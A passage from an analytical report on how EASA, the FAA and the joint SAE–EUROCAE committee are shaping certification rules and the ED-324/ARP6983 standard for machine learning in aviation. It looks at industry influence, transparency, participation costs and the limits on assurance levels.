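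The Omnibus also widened the duty by adding the same kind of paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on aircrew, flight operations and aerodromes, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. EASA's original plan had treated aerodromes as an extra area outside Article 108. But the Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, products whose AI only assists users or improves performance will not automatically face the high-risk obligations if a failure would pose no risk to health or safety. This should exclude few aviation systems that matter for safety, since the test still depends on what happens when the system fails.

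### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA began its response before the Omnibus became law. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA stated on its consultation page that it expected the material to maintain the current level of safety and to benefit innovation and efficiency.

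The agency based this work on Concept Paper Issue 02, so the formal rules started from objectives it had developed with research partners and commenters. The terms of reference call for only a "light" impact assessment, although they list 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that the agency may amend, from airworthiness to pilot licensing. A light assessment is easier to defend for general specifications than for the later changes to particular fields, where the costs and risks will differ more. It also leaves much of the scrutiny to the public consultation.

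The consultation closed in March 2026, about four months after publication, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had reported that the public would have three months to comment. The notice is the first half of a two-part proposal. The second half will apply the general framework to individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it was due in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) reported that the second half was still to come and that EASA's rulemaking system listed the first notice as awaiting responses to comments.

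Meanwhile, the agency has begun the same sequence for more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments for ten weeks. The draft adds Level 3 systems, in which the human may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned in its roadmap.

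### Who asked for what

As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to comments on the 2025 notice, so outsiders could not check from the official record which requests from manufacturers, pilots' unions or others it had accepted or refused. EASA's duty to report on comments applies only to formal rulemaking. The agency wrote Issues 01 and 02 of the concept paper, and made many of the choices that now matter, before formal rulemaking began.

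EASA (2023) asked people to comment on the draft of Issue 02 by filling in a spreadsheet headed "comment-response document" and emailing it back. The final version, published a year later, had 283 pages, up from 240 in the draft. The page count is not enough to tell who prompted the additions or whether they made the guidance stricter.

Some changes have a documented cause. In Issue 02, EASA explained that it had widened its roadmap because certain applicants were turning to AI based on explicit knowledge to meet aviation's high safety standards. Industry clearly influenced the scope of the guidance here, and the change is reassuring because engineers can inspect such methods more easily. Other changes came from lawmakers. The first roadmap defined AI as any technology that "appears to emulate the performance of a human", and EASA later replaced this with the wording of the proposed AI Act.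 *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of November 2025 slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, compares the agency's ethics objectives with the Act's articles. It shows that EASA kept several objectives unchanged and moved over-reliance on AI to its guidance on human factors.

In other cases it is unclear whether EASA's position came from industry. In August 2025 EASA held a panel on AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, with speakers from Airbus Protect and Swiss International Air Lines. A year later it told Asian and Pacific regulators that such a tool might need no separate qualification if somebody fully and independently checked its output. Companies have reason to welcome this position because qualifying a tool costs money. It is also sound engineering if the checks are as thorough as EASA assumes. The panel came before EASA stated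 this position, but that does not establish that the companies asked for it.

It is easier to see who has access to the agency than who influences its decisions. The same two-day meeting included presentations on the Boeing taxiing project and on a Lufthansa Group assistant for troubleshooting, and EASA (2025) also listed speakers from Airbus, Rolls-Royce, Thales, Collins and Honeywell. Researchers from universities and public institutes took part, but the agenda listed no speaker from a pilots' or air traffic controllers' union. EASA has separately gathered aviation professionals' views on the ethics of AI, and unions can comment on its drafts like anyone else. But unions cannot offer the agency a prototype to study, and by the time they can comment on a finished draft, EASA has already chosen which systems to use in developing it.

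## How the FAA agrees requirements one application at a time

The FAA relies on applicants' products even more than EASA does. It starts with real projects, agrees with each applicant on what evidence will count, and plans to write guidance once it has enough agreements to generalise from. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this approach "applications-first" and EASA's, which began with concept papers, "standards-first".

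In spring 2022 an advisory subcommittee told the FAA that companies needed a published, phased plan (Pham 2023, *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*). The agency hired a chief scientific adviser on AI that June and began writing the plan in May 2023 (Pham 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). Meanwhile, its staff held technical exchange meetings at which manufacturers described what they hoped to build. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* dates these meetings to 2022 and 2023, while the FAA gives 2023 and 2024. The FAA released the plan at another expert meeting in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap, and The Air Current wrote that the agency had by then "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA".

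### Existing rules until they fail

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* has seven principles. The most consequential is to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. Three others are to introduce AI in small steps, to gain experience first where the risk is lower, as in experimental aircraft and small drones, and to use industry consensus standards where they suit aviation. Another limits the plan to safety and excludes wider social effects. Bias in training data still matters if it affects safety, so a system that monitors pilots' health must work for pilots of every ethnicity.

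The FAA also tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a person, because responsibility must stay with the designer. In comments released by the FAA (2025), the advisory subcommittee wanted this principle clarified, arguing that future AI might be able to reason or negotiate with pilots. Even if it could, that would not make a machine answerable for an accident. The seventh principle separates AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning.

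The FAA states on *Technical Discipline*, its web page about the adviser's work, that the safety of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is consistent with the first principle, because the FAA expects the regulations themselves to be adequate for a trained network but accepts that the software guidance beneath them is not. It therefore keeps the legal requirement and looks for a new means of compliance.

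One candidate is Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA has studied with NASA and industry. Under it, a developer argues that a system has three properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people need. Correctness means the system does what the specification requires. Innocuity means anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI, since a network may have learned behaviour that nobody specified.

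### Learned and learning AI

A "learned" system finishes training before it enters service and then stays fixed. The FAA can assess it as it would any other design. The manufacturer may collect data in flight, retrain the model and release an update, but each new version needs its own assurance.

A "learning" system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can assess every version in advance. The manufacturer would have to show that the learning process cannot make the system unsafe. The FAA thinks this may require new regulations, for example on continuous monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024 it expected such systems to remain a research topic for more than three years. It thought authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

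Manufacturers emphasise that a fixed network is predictable. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, telling a business aviation conference that a frozen model gives "same input, same output every time". This makes tests repeatable and helps accident investigators, but a fixed network can also make the same mistake every time, and freezing it doesn't show how it will handle inputs that nobody tested. The distinction may also come under commercial pressure. On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation hoped for periodic updates to trained models without full recertification, and wanted regulators and industry to define the procedure together.

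### The Collins cruise-level function

The FAA settles new questions of this kind in issue papers. The best-documented example for machine learning is Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network. The pilots decide whether to follow the advice, which put the function at DAL D. Ford said that the function offered no new capability and that Collins's goal was to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

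Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Collins submitted a white paper on the network's architecture, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate.
2. The paper also described the training: how engineers collected and selected the data, which tools they used and how they set them.
3. As evidence of performance, Collins supplied test results on accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.
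4. The FAA evaluated this material within its existing certification framework, and the two sides agreed on how it could show compliance with the airworthiness rules.
5. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, numbered SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report how large the network was, how many tests Collins ran, what accuracy the FAA accepted or how the two sides handled traceability. An approved issue paper settles what the firm has to show, but the firm must still show it before the equipment can be approved.

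The paper's three authors work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, and Darren Cofer, the Collins author, was writing about his own employer's project. They conclude that the case shows new machine learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". This conclusion is too broad because Collins was testing the approach where it was most likely to work, since Dmitriev and colleagues had already argued that a frozen network could meet every DO-178C objective at Level D.

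The function was also easy to test, because a conventional algorithm can calculate the right altitude. Engineers can generate as many correct answers as they need and compare the network's output with them. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes this use of AI, as a fast substitute for a known calculation, from recognising features in an image and from perceiving the aircraft's surroundings, where no such calculation exists.

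A small numerical network also permits a kind of proof that is impractical for a camera system. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method that Collins demonstrated on an avionics network, whose function the paper does not name. Engineers divide the range of possible inputs into regions. For each region, they use a solver to try to prove that the network's error stays below a set threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and divide the region further. A complete proof covers every permitted input, so it does not depend on how often each input occurs in service. That dependence is the main weakness of the statistical bounds that EASA asks for.

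The difficulty is the number of regions. Suppose a function has five inputs, such as weight and air temperature, and engineers split the range of each into 20 intervals. This gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, regions, which a computer can work through. But a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Splitting the range of each pixel in two gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ regions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

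Such analysis can find faults as well as rule them out. In slides on a Boeing collision-avoidance network, Cofer (2023) reported that the simulated aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn when an oncoming aircraft was at the minimum distance.

In its meetings with industry, the FAA has also described what it wants to know about any trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics:

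- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions;
- the expected error when it makes predictions;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Applicants would set requirements for each characteristic and supply evidence that the deployed system meets them. For a cruise-level function, the fifth characteristic could mean checking that a few kilograms of extra weight does not change the recommended altitude by thousands of feet. The list concerns the finished model, whereas EASA's learning assurance also covers how the firm built it. The FAA's approach gives firms more freedom to choose their methods and is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. But the last item depends on defining the valid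 inputs, which is far easier for weights and temperatures than for everything a camera might see.

### What later applicants inherit

Working from a real product let the FAA and Collins discuss an actual dataset and test results. If their method turns out to have a gap, the FAA can ask the next applicant for something better without amending a regulation. The FAA doubts that any single guideline could define the right evidence for every use of AI. A general standard written too early might require useless work for some products and miss the dangers of others.

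The disadvantage is that early agreements tend to become the starting point for later ones. The FAA plans to turn several issue papers on a similar use of AI into a certification position paper, which states a stable policy. Eventually it plans to issue advisory circulars. It is also working directly with "leading" applicants to identify common criteria. A firm that applies early can therefore influence the method for its competitors, even if it only meant to get its own product approved.

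According to the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), an applicant that wants to use lithium batteries in a small aeroplane, for example, can simply cite the relevant position papers in its certification plan. If it departs from them, it needs its own issue paper. A newcomer may propose a different method, but it has to spend time and money persuading the FAA. Decisions made in individual cases can also become part of the regulations. In June 2026 the FAA proposed adding frequently used approvals to the Part 25 standards for large aeroplanes, according to Ryan's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026).

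Outsiders may find it difficult to examine the early agreements. The FAA provides some of the memos on its list only on request, including one on 3D-printed parts that applicants get from their certification office. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI so that firms know what to expect. A start-up with no earlier project to learn from needs these papers even more than a large manufacturer does. Firms have good reason to keep training data and designs confidential, but the FAA could publish the tests and acceptance criteria without them.

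The FAA responds to the worry about precedent partly by saying that no single case will set policy, because a position paper must draw on several. It also holds open, non-binding meetings where firms share what they have learned, and it starts with uses where a mistake would do little harm. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the FAA and now works for the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, told the panel that the agency wants industry to "help teach the regulator". He contrasted building from concrete examples with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. Jon Damush, chief executive of the avionics maker uAvionix, said early and honest engagement helps both sides learn and builds trust.

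These are good reasons to begin with cases, but they do not justify keeping the results private. Firms decide what to disclose at a meeting, and even several issue papers may reflect the methods of a few large companies. Collins, for instance, supplied the FAA's cruise-level case and co-wrote EASA's report on formal methods. Its expertise is valuable to both authorities, but they have therefore learned partly from the same source.

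EASA also settles early projects individually, through certification review items, but its objectives were already public, so an applicant could compare EASA's requests with a text on which others had commented. In the United States, an early applicant has only the roadmap's broad principles for comparison. However, the American approach produced an agreed method for a specific product before EASA proposed its first formal rules on AI in November 2025. This approach was a reasonable way to learn with a low-risk system that advises on cruising altitude. It would be much harder to defend for a system that could cause a crash, because the public would have no written standard for judging the agreement.

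At a congressional hearing in December 2025, makers of air taxis and related components also expressed concern about the lack of identified certification standards for novel aircraft, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A House bill introduced in February 2026 would require the FAA to adopt documented criteria for creating issue papers and for turning recurring ones into stable policy, according to congress.wiki's *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026). The Senate version would turn stable issue papers into published policy or advisory circulars. This would help small firms by showing them what earlier applicants had agreed, but it could also entrench a weak method sooner unless the FAA reviewed it independently before publication.

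### Progress since the roadmap

The FAA planned to draft two documents by the end of 2024: a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo listing points to discuss with them. It expected the first position papers on AI in early 2026. Its list of 30 March 2026 has one entry on AI, in a category the FAA defines as "No standards or guidance in place yet". Under this entry, applicants who plan to use AI must coordinate with the agency's policy division and may need an issue paper. The list cites position papers on batteries, headsets and drones, but none on AI.

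Applicants for small aeroplanes thus already have to disclose their plans, but the fuller guidance is late. The disclosure statement was not open for comment on 28 September either, when the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. The FAA promised to update its roadmap periodically, but appears not to have issued a second version. Some of this delay follows from the FAA's method, because it cannot generalise until several applicants have completed the process.

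*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report published in June on work done between 2021 and 2024, evaluated existing ways to test and verify AI. It also examined run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor watches the system and can switch to a safer backup. The report recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. That recommendation supports the FAA's view that current software methods are inadequate, but it suggests the agency will have to add more to its existing processes than the roadmap's first principle implies.

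A second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), applied Overarching Properties to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The system is Level A, which makes it far more critical than anything in the Collins case. The researchers worked out what a safety argument would have to contain, but they did not certify a product and acknowledged that the approach needs further work. The gap between this system and an altitude adviser shows that the FAA still has much to learn from real applications.

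Differences between the FAA and EASA are expensive for manufacturers, which may have to prove the same network safe twice. The two authorities have pledged to "fully leverage" the US–EU safety agreement and to cooperate more closely on new technologies, but the pledge does not oblige either to accept the other's findings on machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues propose joint pilot projects and special conditions that both would accept. They also want both authorities to be ready to endorse the forthcoming standard ED-324 / ARP6983, although the FAA has reservations about the standard's emphasis on the development process and EASA worries that it will arrive too late for EASA's own rules.

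## The committee where manufacturers and regulators write the technical standard

ED-324 / ARP6983 comes from a joint committee of two private standards bodies, SAE International in the United States (whose half is called G-34) and EUROCAE in Europe (WG-114). The two bodies announced the committee in June 2019, and it held its first joint plenary meeting in March 2020, according to *AI in aviation* (Olivio, 2024). After the Statement of Concerns, the committee published a taxonomy of AI techniques in December 2024. Its main task is to write a standard that authorities will accept as a means of compliance for machine learning on aircraft and in air traffic control.

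### Who takes part

SAE International and EUROCAE list the committee's contributors as industry, authorities and universities. SAE Update (2024) reported that about 40 people attended its plenary meeting in Brazil in December 2023 and more than 100 joined online. The aircraft maker Embraer hosted the meeting and employed Olivio, then the committee's vice chair, as an AI researcher.

The other officers also come from industry or close to it. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as chairs, a secretary from the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products, and a document editor from the research cooperative AVSI. Kaakai was also lead author of *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022), which set out the development process intended as the core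 of the standard. Someone who proposes a method and later chairs the group that decides on it has considerable influence, although few people know both avionics certification and machine learning well enough to do either job.

Six subgroups do most of the writing. They cover applications, the machine learning development process, implementation and verification, system safety, human factors, and information security. The information security subgroup dates only from 2025.

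### Whether regulators vote

EASA, the FAA and Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, all send staff to G-34. SAE Update calls them "authority liaisons". Under SAE's *Organization and Operating Procedures* (2015), a liaison receives each ballot and may comment on it but has no vote. This suggests that the regulators advise and other members decide, assuming SAE Update uses the word in the same sense. Some regulators' engineers may still vote, because the procedures also allow them to become voting members in a "general interest" category, which the chair is supposed to keep in balance with producers and users.

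Voting would not commit the FAA in any case. The agency's internal order *Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2024) allows employees to vote only if management authorises it and the agency has confirmed that the vote represents its views. The order treats a vote mainly as a way to tell industry whether the FAA knows of problems with the text.

On paper, company engineers have more freedom than FAA staff. SAE's members act as individuals and not as agents of their employers, whereas FAA staff must represent the agency and may not contradict its established views. The engineers' independence is doubtful because their employers pay for their time and will have to apply the standard. Treating members as individuals also makes company influence hard to trace. SAE tells committee secretaries not to link members to companies in the minutes. Outsiders may read the minutes at SAE's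 offices in Pennsylvania during business hours but may not photocopy or scan them.

EASA has a more formal role on the European side. EUROCAE's Council approves the publication of every document, and EASA held one of the Council's 19 seats in 2025–26, alongside Airbus, Thales, Collins, Honeywell and others. EASA also sits on the technical committee that advises the Council, where it is the only member listed as a regulatory authority (EUROCAE's annual report names the members of both). EASA probably has much more influence than its one seat formally gives it, because the other members would have little reason to publish a means of compliance that EASA had told them it would refuse.

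### From draft to standard

The text has to pass through the procedures of both organisations:

1. **Drafting.** The subgroups write, and plenary meetings settle disagreements between them. The committee expected Draft 5B in January 2024 and had reached Draft 7 by August 2025.
2. **SAE committee ballot.** Voting members have 28 days to approve, disapprove or waive, which means that the subject is outside their expertise. At least half must respond, and three-quarters of those who respond must approve.
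3. **Comment resolution.** A member who disapproves must give reasons and propose other wording. The person responsible for the draft accepts each comment or explains why not, and all but minor editorial changes go back to a ballot.
4. **Open consultation.** EUROCAE shows the draft to anyone who registers, whether or not they are members.
5. **Council approval.** SAE's Aerospace Council holds its own ballot, and EUROCAE's Council decides on publication.

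Under SAE's definition of consensus, approval from about a third of a committee's voting members can be enough to pass a standard. In an example from SAE's procedures, two of a committee's 26 voting members waive, 12 of the remaining 24 must respond, and 9 of those 12 must approve. Unresolved objections go to the Aerospace Council with the committee's response. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *SAE International & ARINC IA* notes that votes belong to individuals. A company that sends several engineers may therefore have several votes, unless the committee's guidelines or the chair's duty of balance prevents it.

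The first SAE ballot on ED-324 / ARP6983 closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Many people evidently read the draft closely, but their comments may have ranged from punctuation to the whole approach. The committee was still working through them when EUROCAE opened its consultation on 1 August, so the public was reading a text that was already changing.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a first standard for machine learning until mid-September, giving people 45 days, most of them in August. Later that year EUROCAE allowed three months for comments on a revised standard for environmental testing of equipment, citing the standard's importance to the industry. ED-324 warranted the longer period at least as much, particularly for outsiders who had not followed the earlier drafts.

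The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE listed a target of 31 December 2025 on its page about the group. By August the committee was giving the FAA a date of June 2026, and EUROCAE then gave the third quarter of 2026 in its annual report. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting scheduled for 7 December.

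Such delays are common in aviation standards. Linda Lavik, who chairs EUROCAE's group on satellite-based landing systems, said in an interview that one of the group's standards took about a decade (EUROCAE, 2026). One difficulty was that too few makers of airborne equipment took part. The machine learning committee has plenty of manufacturers, but it has to agree on a new method that has no service record.

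### What the draft covers

The draft's central concept is the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them, which the manufacturer treats as a single unit for assurance. It may contain several ordinary pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single piece.

In Dmitriev and colleagues' runway sign reader, for example, the constituent could include the network and the code that crops and scales each camera image for it. The cockpit display would remain outside and follow the existing standards. The choice of boundary affects how much evidence engineers need. They could miss a fault that occurs only when the cropping code and network run together if they left the code out, while including the display would apply the new process to software that does not need it.

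Work starts with the usual safety assessment of the whole system, which determines the assurance level. If the level is higher than C, the manufacturer cannot use the standard. Otherwise, the manufacturer sets requirements for the constituent's performance and data, and the level determines which objectives apply and what records the manufacturer must keep. After training, engineers implement the model in software and hardware under the existing standards, DO-178C and DO-254. The committee regards a deployed model as ordinary software that is qualified if and only if it is correct.

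This approach depends heavily on the performance requirement. In its slides for the FAA, the committee called safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Such a threshold is only as reliable as the data behind it, and whoever sets it also decides how much risk to accept.

The standard's status changed during drafting. In 2022, Kaakai and colleagues called it AS6983, an Aerospace Standard, which is the category SAE uses for specific requirements. It is now an Aerospace Recommended Practice, which SAE defines as a guide that may include material not yet broadly accepted. That definition fits the state of the field, and the new category need not reduce the document's legal importance, because ARP4754, the established guide to developing aircraft systems, is also a Recommended Practice.

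### Whose interest the limits serve

The first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service. This limit makes the authorities' job manageable because they can assess one fixed version. It also suits established avionics companies such as Collins, whose cruise-level function is a network trained this way. A firm that wants to use reinforcement learning will have to negotiate its own terms with the authority. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, but its preliminary report is not due until June 2027.

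The committee justifies the ceiling at DAL C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Passengers on large aircraft benefit most directly, since the ceiling keeps learned models out of functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. Regulators benefit too, because there is no accepted method for those levels and they would find it hard to reject a standard that claimed to supply one. The ceiling also let committee members agree on the first issue, which SAE Update described as a "minimum viable product", without first settling the hardest questions.

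The ceiling might also protect manufacturers that already sell conventional systems for critical functions, because a start-up with a learned alternative cannot use the standard to compete with them. There is little sign that this was the motive, since large manufacturers also seem to want machine learning in critical functions, as Boeing's work on automatic taxiing suggests, and EASA adopted the same limit in its own guidance.

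The ceiling gives less protection in small aircraft than it appears to. EUROCAE, describing another group's work, notes that a catastrophic failure leads to DAL A on a large passenger aeroplane but may require only DAL C on many light aircraft. A learned model could therefore stay within the limit and still perform a function whose failure would kill everyone on board. This is consistent with certification rules, which have long accepted higher risks for light aircraft than for airliners. But the first critical uses of the standard may well be in small aircraft as a result, and their owners and passengers have even less of a voice in the drafting than airlines do.

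The draft also excludes human factors and information security. This makes the standard quicker to finish, which benefits manufacturers. Pilots and air traffic controllers bear most of the risk, because a network that performs well in tests can still mislead the person who relies on it. Two subgroups aim to finish reports on these subjects at the end of 2026, but the reports will assess concerns without setting objectives. In Europe, EASA's proposed rules would fill part of the gap because they include human factors.

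Manufacturers will also have to wait for help in applying the standard, though the companies that wrote it will need that help least. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026. EUROCAE now expects them, and a separate report of supporting information, in June 2027, six months after the standard.

### How a private text acquires legal force

A standard from SAE or EUROCAE gains legal force only when an authority recognises it. The FAA's order lists ways to do this, including advisory circulars, technical standard orders, policy statements and rulemaking. EASA would normally use its Acceptable Means of Compliance.

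If both authorities recognised ED-324 / ARP6983, it would be optional, as DO-178C is, but most firms would follow it. Aircraft manufacturers could also write the standard into their contracts, which would bind suppliers that had no part in drafting it.

An authority does not have to accept the whole text. For instance, EASA could recognise the objectives on data and training but add its own on human factors, or accept the standard only for certain uses.

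In Europe, the order of events has complicated this choice. By December 2023, the committee was comparing its objectives with those in EASA's draft Issue 02. EASA then based its proposed rules on the final version of Issue 02. EUROCAE reports that EASA referred to the draft of ED-324 when it published those rules in November 2025. The committee was still revising that draft in response to comments, and it hopes EASA will eventually recognise the finished standard.

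Each side was therefore relying on a text that the other had not finished. People commenting on EASA's proposal had to judge rules that depended partly on a document that was still changing. EUROCAE's consultation for non-members had ended about eight weeks before the proposal appeared. Under SAE's procedures, committees may not list proposed drafts as references in SAE's own publications.

If EASA's guidance and the industry standard call for similar evidence, the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if two groups of experts had reached the same conclusion separately. The committee had EASA's objectives while it worked, and EASA's staff advised it, so an error in the shared approach could easily appear in both documents.

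EASA cited the draft for practical reasons. It could not wait indefinitely for a standard that was repeatedly delayed, and ignoring the draft might have left manufacturers with two incompatible sets of objectives. A reference in a proposal is also not binding. The problem would become serious if EASA adopted final rules that relied on the draft, or accepted the published version without checking what had changed. EASA could resolve most of the problem by naming a dated edition and explaining any differences from the draft.

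### The cost of taking part

SAE charges nothing for committee membership. EUROCAE's *Membership* lists annual fees from €1,000 for organisations with a turnover below €500,000 to €28,000 for those above €10 billion. A firm with a turnover of €400,000 therefore pays 0.25% of it, while the largest firms pay less than 0.0003%. Joining a single working group costs €700 for an individual and €950 for a company, but only full members may nominate chairs or vote at the general assembly.

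Time is a bigger obstacle than fees. The December 2023 plenary was the committee's 24th and lasted four days. If the others were as long, someone who attended them all had spent 96 working days in plenaries, not counting subgroup work or travel. Airbus can assign an engineer to this, but a start-up with ten employees or a passengers' association probably cannot. Newcomers also need time to become effective. Lavik, who works for Indra, a large supplier, found her first EUROCAE meetings "somewhat overwhelming" and needed quite a few to understand the process.

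Research on who dominates standards bodies suggests that such costs matter. An older EUROCAE membership page appealed to companies' commercial interests, describing the organisation as "representing my interests and supporting my business opportunities". Membership organisations ordinarily offer this, but it fits poorly with the public role EUROCAE's standards acquire once a regulator adopts them.

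### Paying to read the rules

Outsiders who want to check a finished standard usually have to buy it. SAE's standards cost about $90 each, and GAMA puts EUROCAE's at roughly €30 to €500. EUROCAE's members and FAA staff receive EUROCAE's standards free. The price of one document is small for an aviation company, but a researcher or journalist following references between standards may need to buy several.

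Public institutions help produce these texts. A European Commission grant supplied 28% of EUROCAE's operating income in 2025, and regulators' staff contribute their time. But SAE owns the copyright in all committee material, including drafts. The FAA tells its employees to notify their managers when a standards body seeks to keep the copyright in a published standard, and notes that standards often include material the FAA has already published.

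The usual defence of charging for standards is that sales pay for the work of writing them. Sales brought in only 8% of EUROCAE's operating income in 2025, while membership fees brought in 48%. Free publication would probably cost EUROCAE more than that 8%, because free access to the documents helps attract members. Judging by these figures, though, it could find other ways to pay for wider access.

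In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which it had withheld to protect copyright. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know had requested them. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

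A harmonised standard is written by a recognised European standards body at the Commission's request, and products that follow it are presumed to meet the law. ED-324 would instead gain legal effect through EASA's recognition, so the ruling does not automatically apply to it. The reasoning still applies fairly well, because a manufacturer that followed a recognised ED-324 would gain a similar advantage, and citizens would also have to read it to find out what the law required in practice. No court has yet settled whether these similarities are enough for the ruling to cover ED-324.

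### Passengers and unions

The committee does not list passenger groups or trade unions among its types of contributor, and none appears on EUROCAE's Council or its technical committee. EUROCAE has cooperation agreements with the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, and with the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. These agreements give both organisations a channel to EUROCAE, but do not ensure that a pilot is present when the committee discusses acceptable error.

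One FAA committee shows that an advisory body can have broader membership. Its *Current Full Committee Roster* includes a representative of the passenger group FlyersRights and an advocate for the victims of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, one of the two 737 MAX crashes. SAE also has a seat. Passenger advocates might have little to add on how to qualify a training tool, but they would have more to say about how much error to tolerate. Pilots would have useful experience of when crews stop checking an automated system.

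Anyone could comment on the draft in August 2025, and SAE must consider comments from interested parties who have no vote. Specialists who know what to look for can make good use of this. But commenters see the text after the committee has chosen its main concepts, and they cannot force a change, so the consultation works better for correcting mistakes than for reopening decisions about scope.

The stronger safeguard is the authority's freedom to reject the standard or add conditions. EASA is in a good position to use that freedom because its concept papers already set out objectives it could apply without ED-324. The FAA has no such text ready, so if it rejected ARP6983, it would have to keep settling the requirements with one applicant at a time.

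## The argument from expertise

Regulators and manufacturers usually defend joint drafting by pointing to what the manufacturers know. Patrick Ky wrote that EASA could not do the work in isolation, and Wes Ryan spoke of industry helping to "teach the regulator". Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Good rules for machine learning need detailed technical knowledge.
2. Firms hold most of that knowledge.
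3. Regulators cannot acquire it fast enough on their own.
4. Firms will share it truthfully enough.

The conclusion is that regulators and firms will write better rules together than regulators would write alone.

### What a rule-writer needs to know

A regulator needs some knowledge of neural networks to see why a perfect structural coverage score means almost nothing, and more to say what evidence should replace it. Other rules require less expertise. EASA could bar machine learning from the two highest assurance levels without knowing how to certify it there, because it only had to see that nobody had an accepted method. A rule that sets a result and leaves the method to the firm also requires less expertise from the regulator, but it works only for less critical functions, whose failure rates testers can measure.

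Firms know the most about their own products. Collins knew how it had selected the training data for its cruise-level function and where the network performed badly, and the FAA had to learn this from Collins. Knowledge of methods is more widely spread. Hoeffding's inequality is in textbooks, Butler and Finelli worked for NASA, and Dmitriev and colleagues published their analysis of Level D. Regulators therefore mainly need firms' data and experience of failures, which firms also have the most reason to keep confidential.

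### Whether regulators can keep up

The FAA is short of technical staff in general. Its aviation safety organisation had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the FAA's *Fiscal Year 2026–2035 Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. In fiscal year 2025 it hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424. It also hired 60 safety engineers, who evaluate designs against the rules, and lost 91, as AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reported. The FAA states in its workforce plan that it expanded its engineering workforce, which is hard to reconcile with a net loss of 31.

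The agency plans to hire 90 engineers in fiscal year 2026. If losses fall to 66, the annual average it forecasts for the next decade, it will have a net gain of 24 engineers but still have fewer than before 2025.

The shortage of FAA inspectors has drawn more attention. Mitch Behm, the Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general, told Congress that the shortage made it difficult to complete all required inspections and retain institutional knowledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). But inspectors mostly check operators and manufacturers, so this is stronger evidence about the FAA's ability to enforce rules than about its ability to write them.

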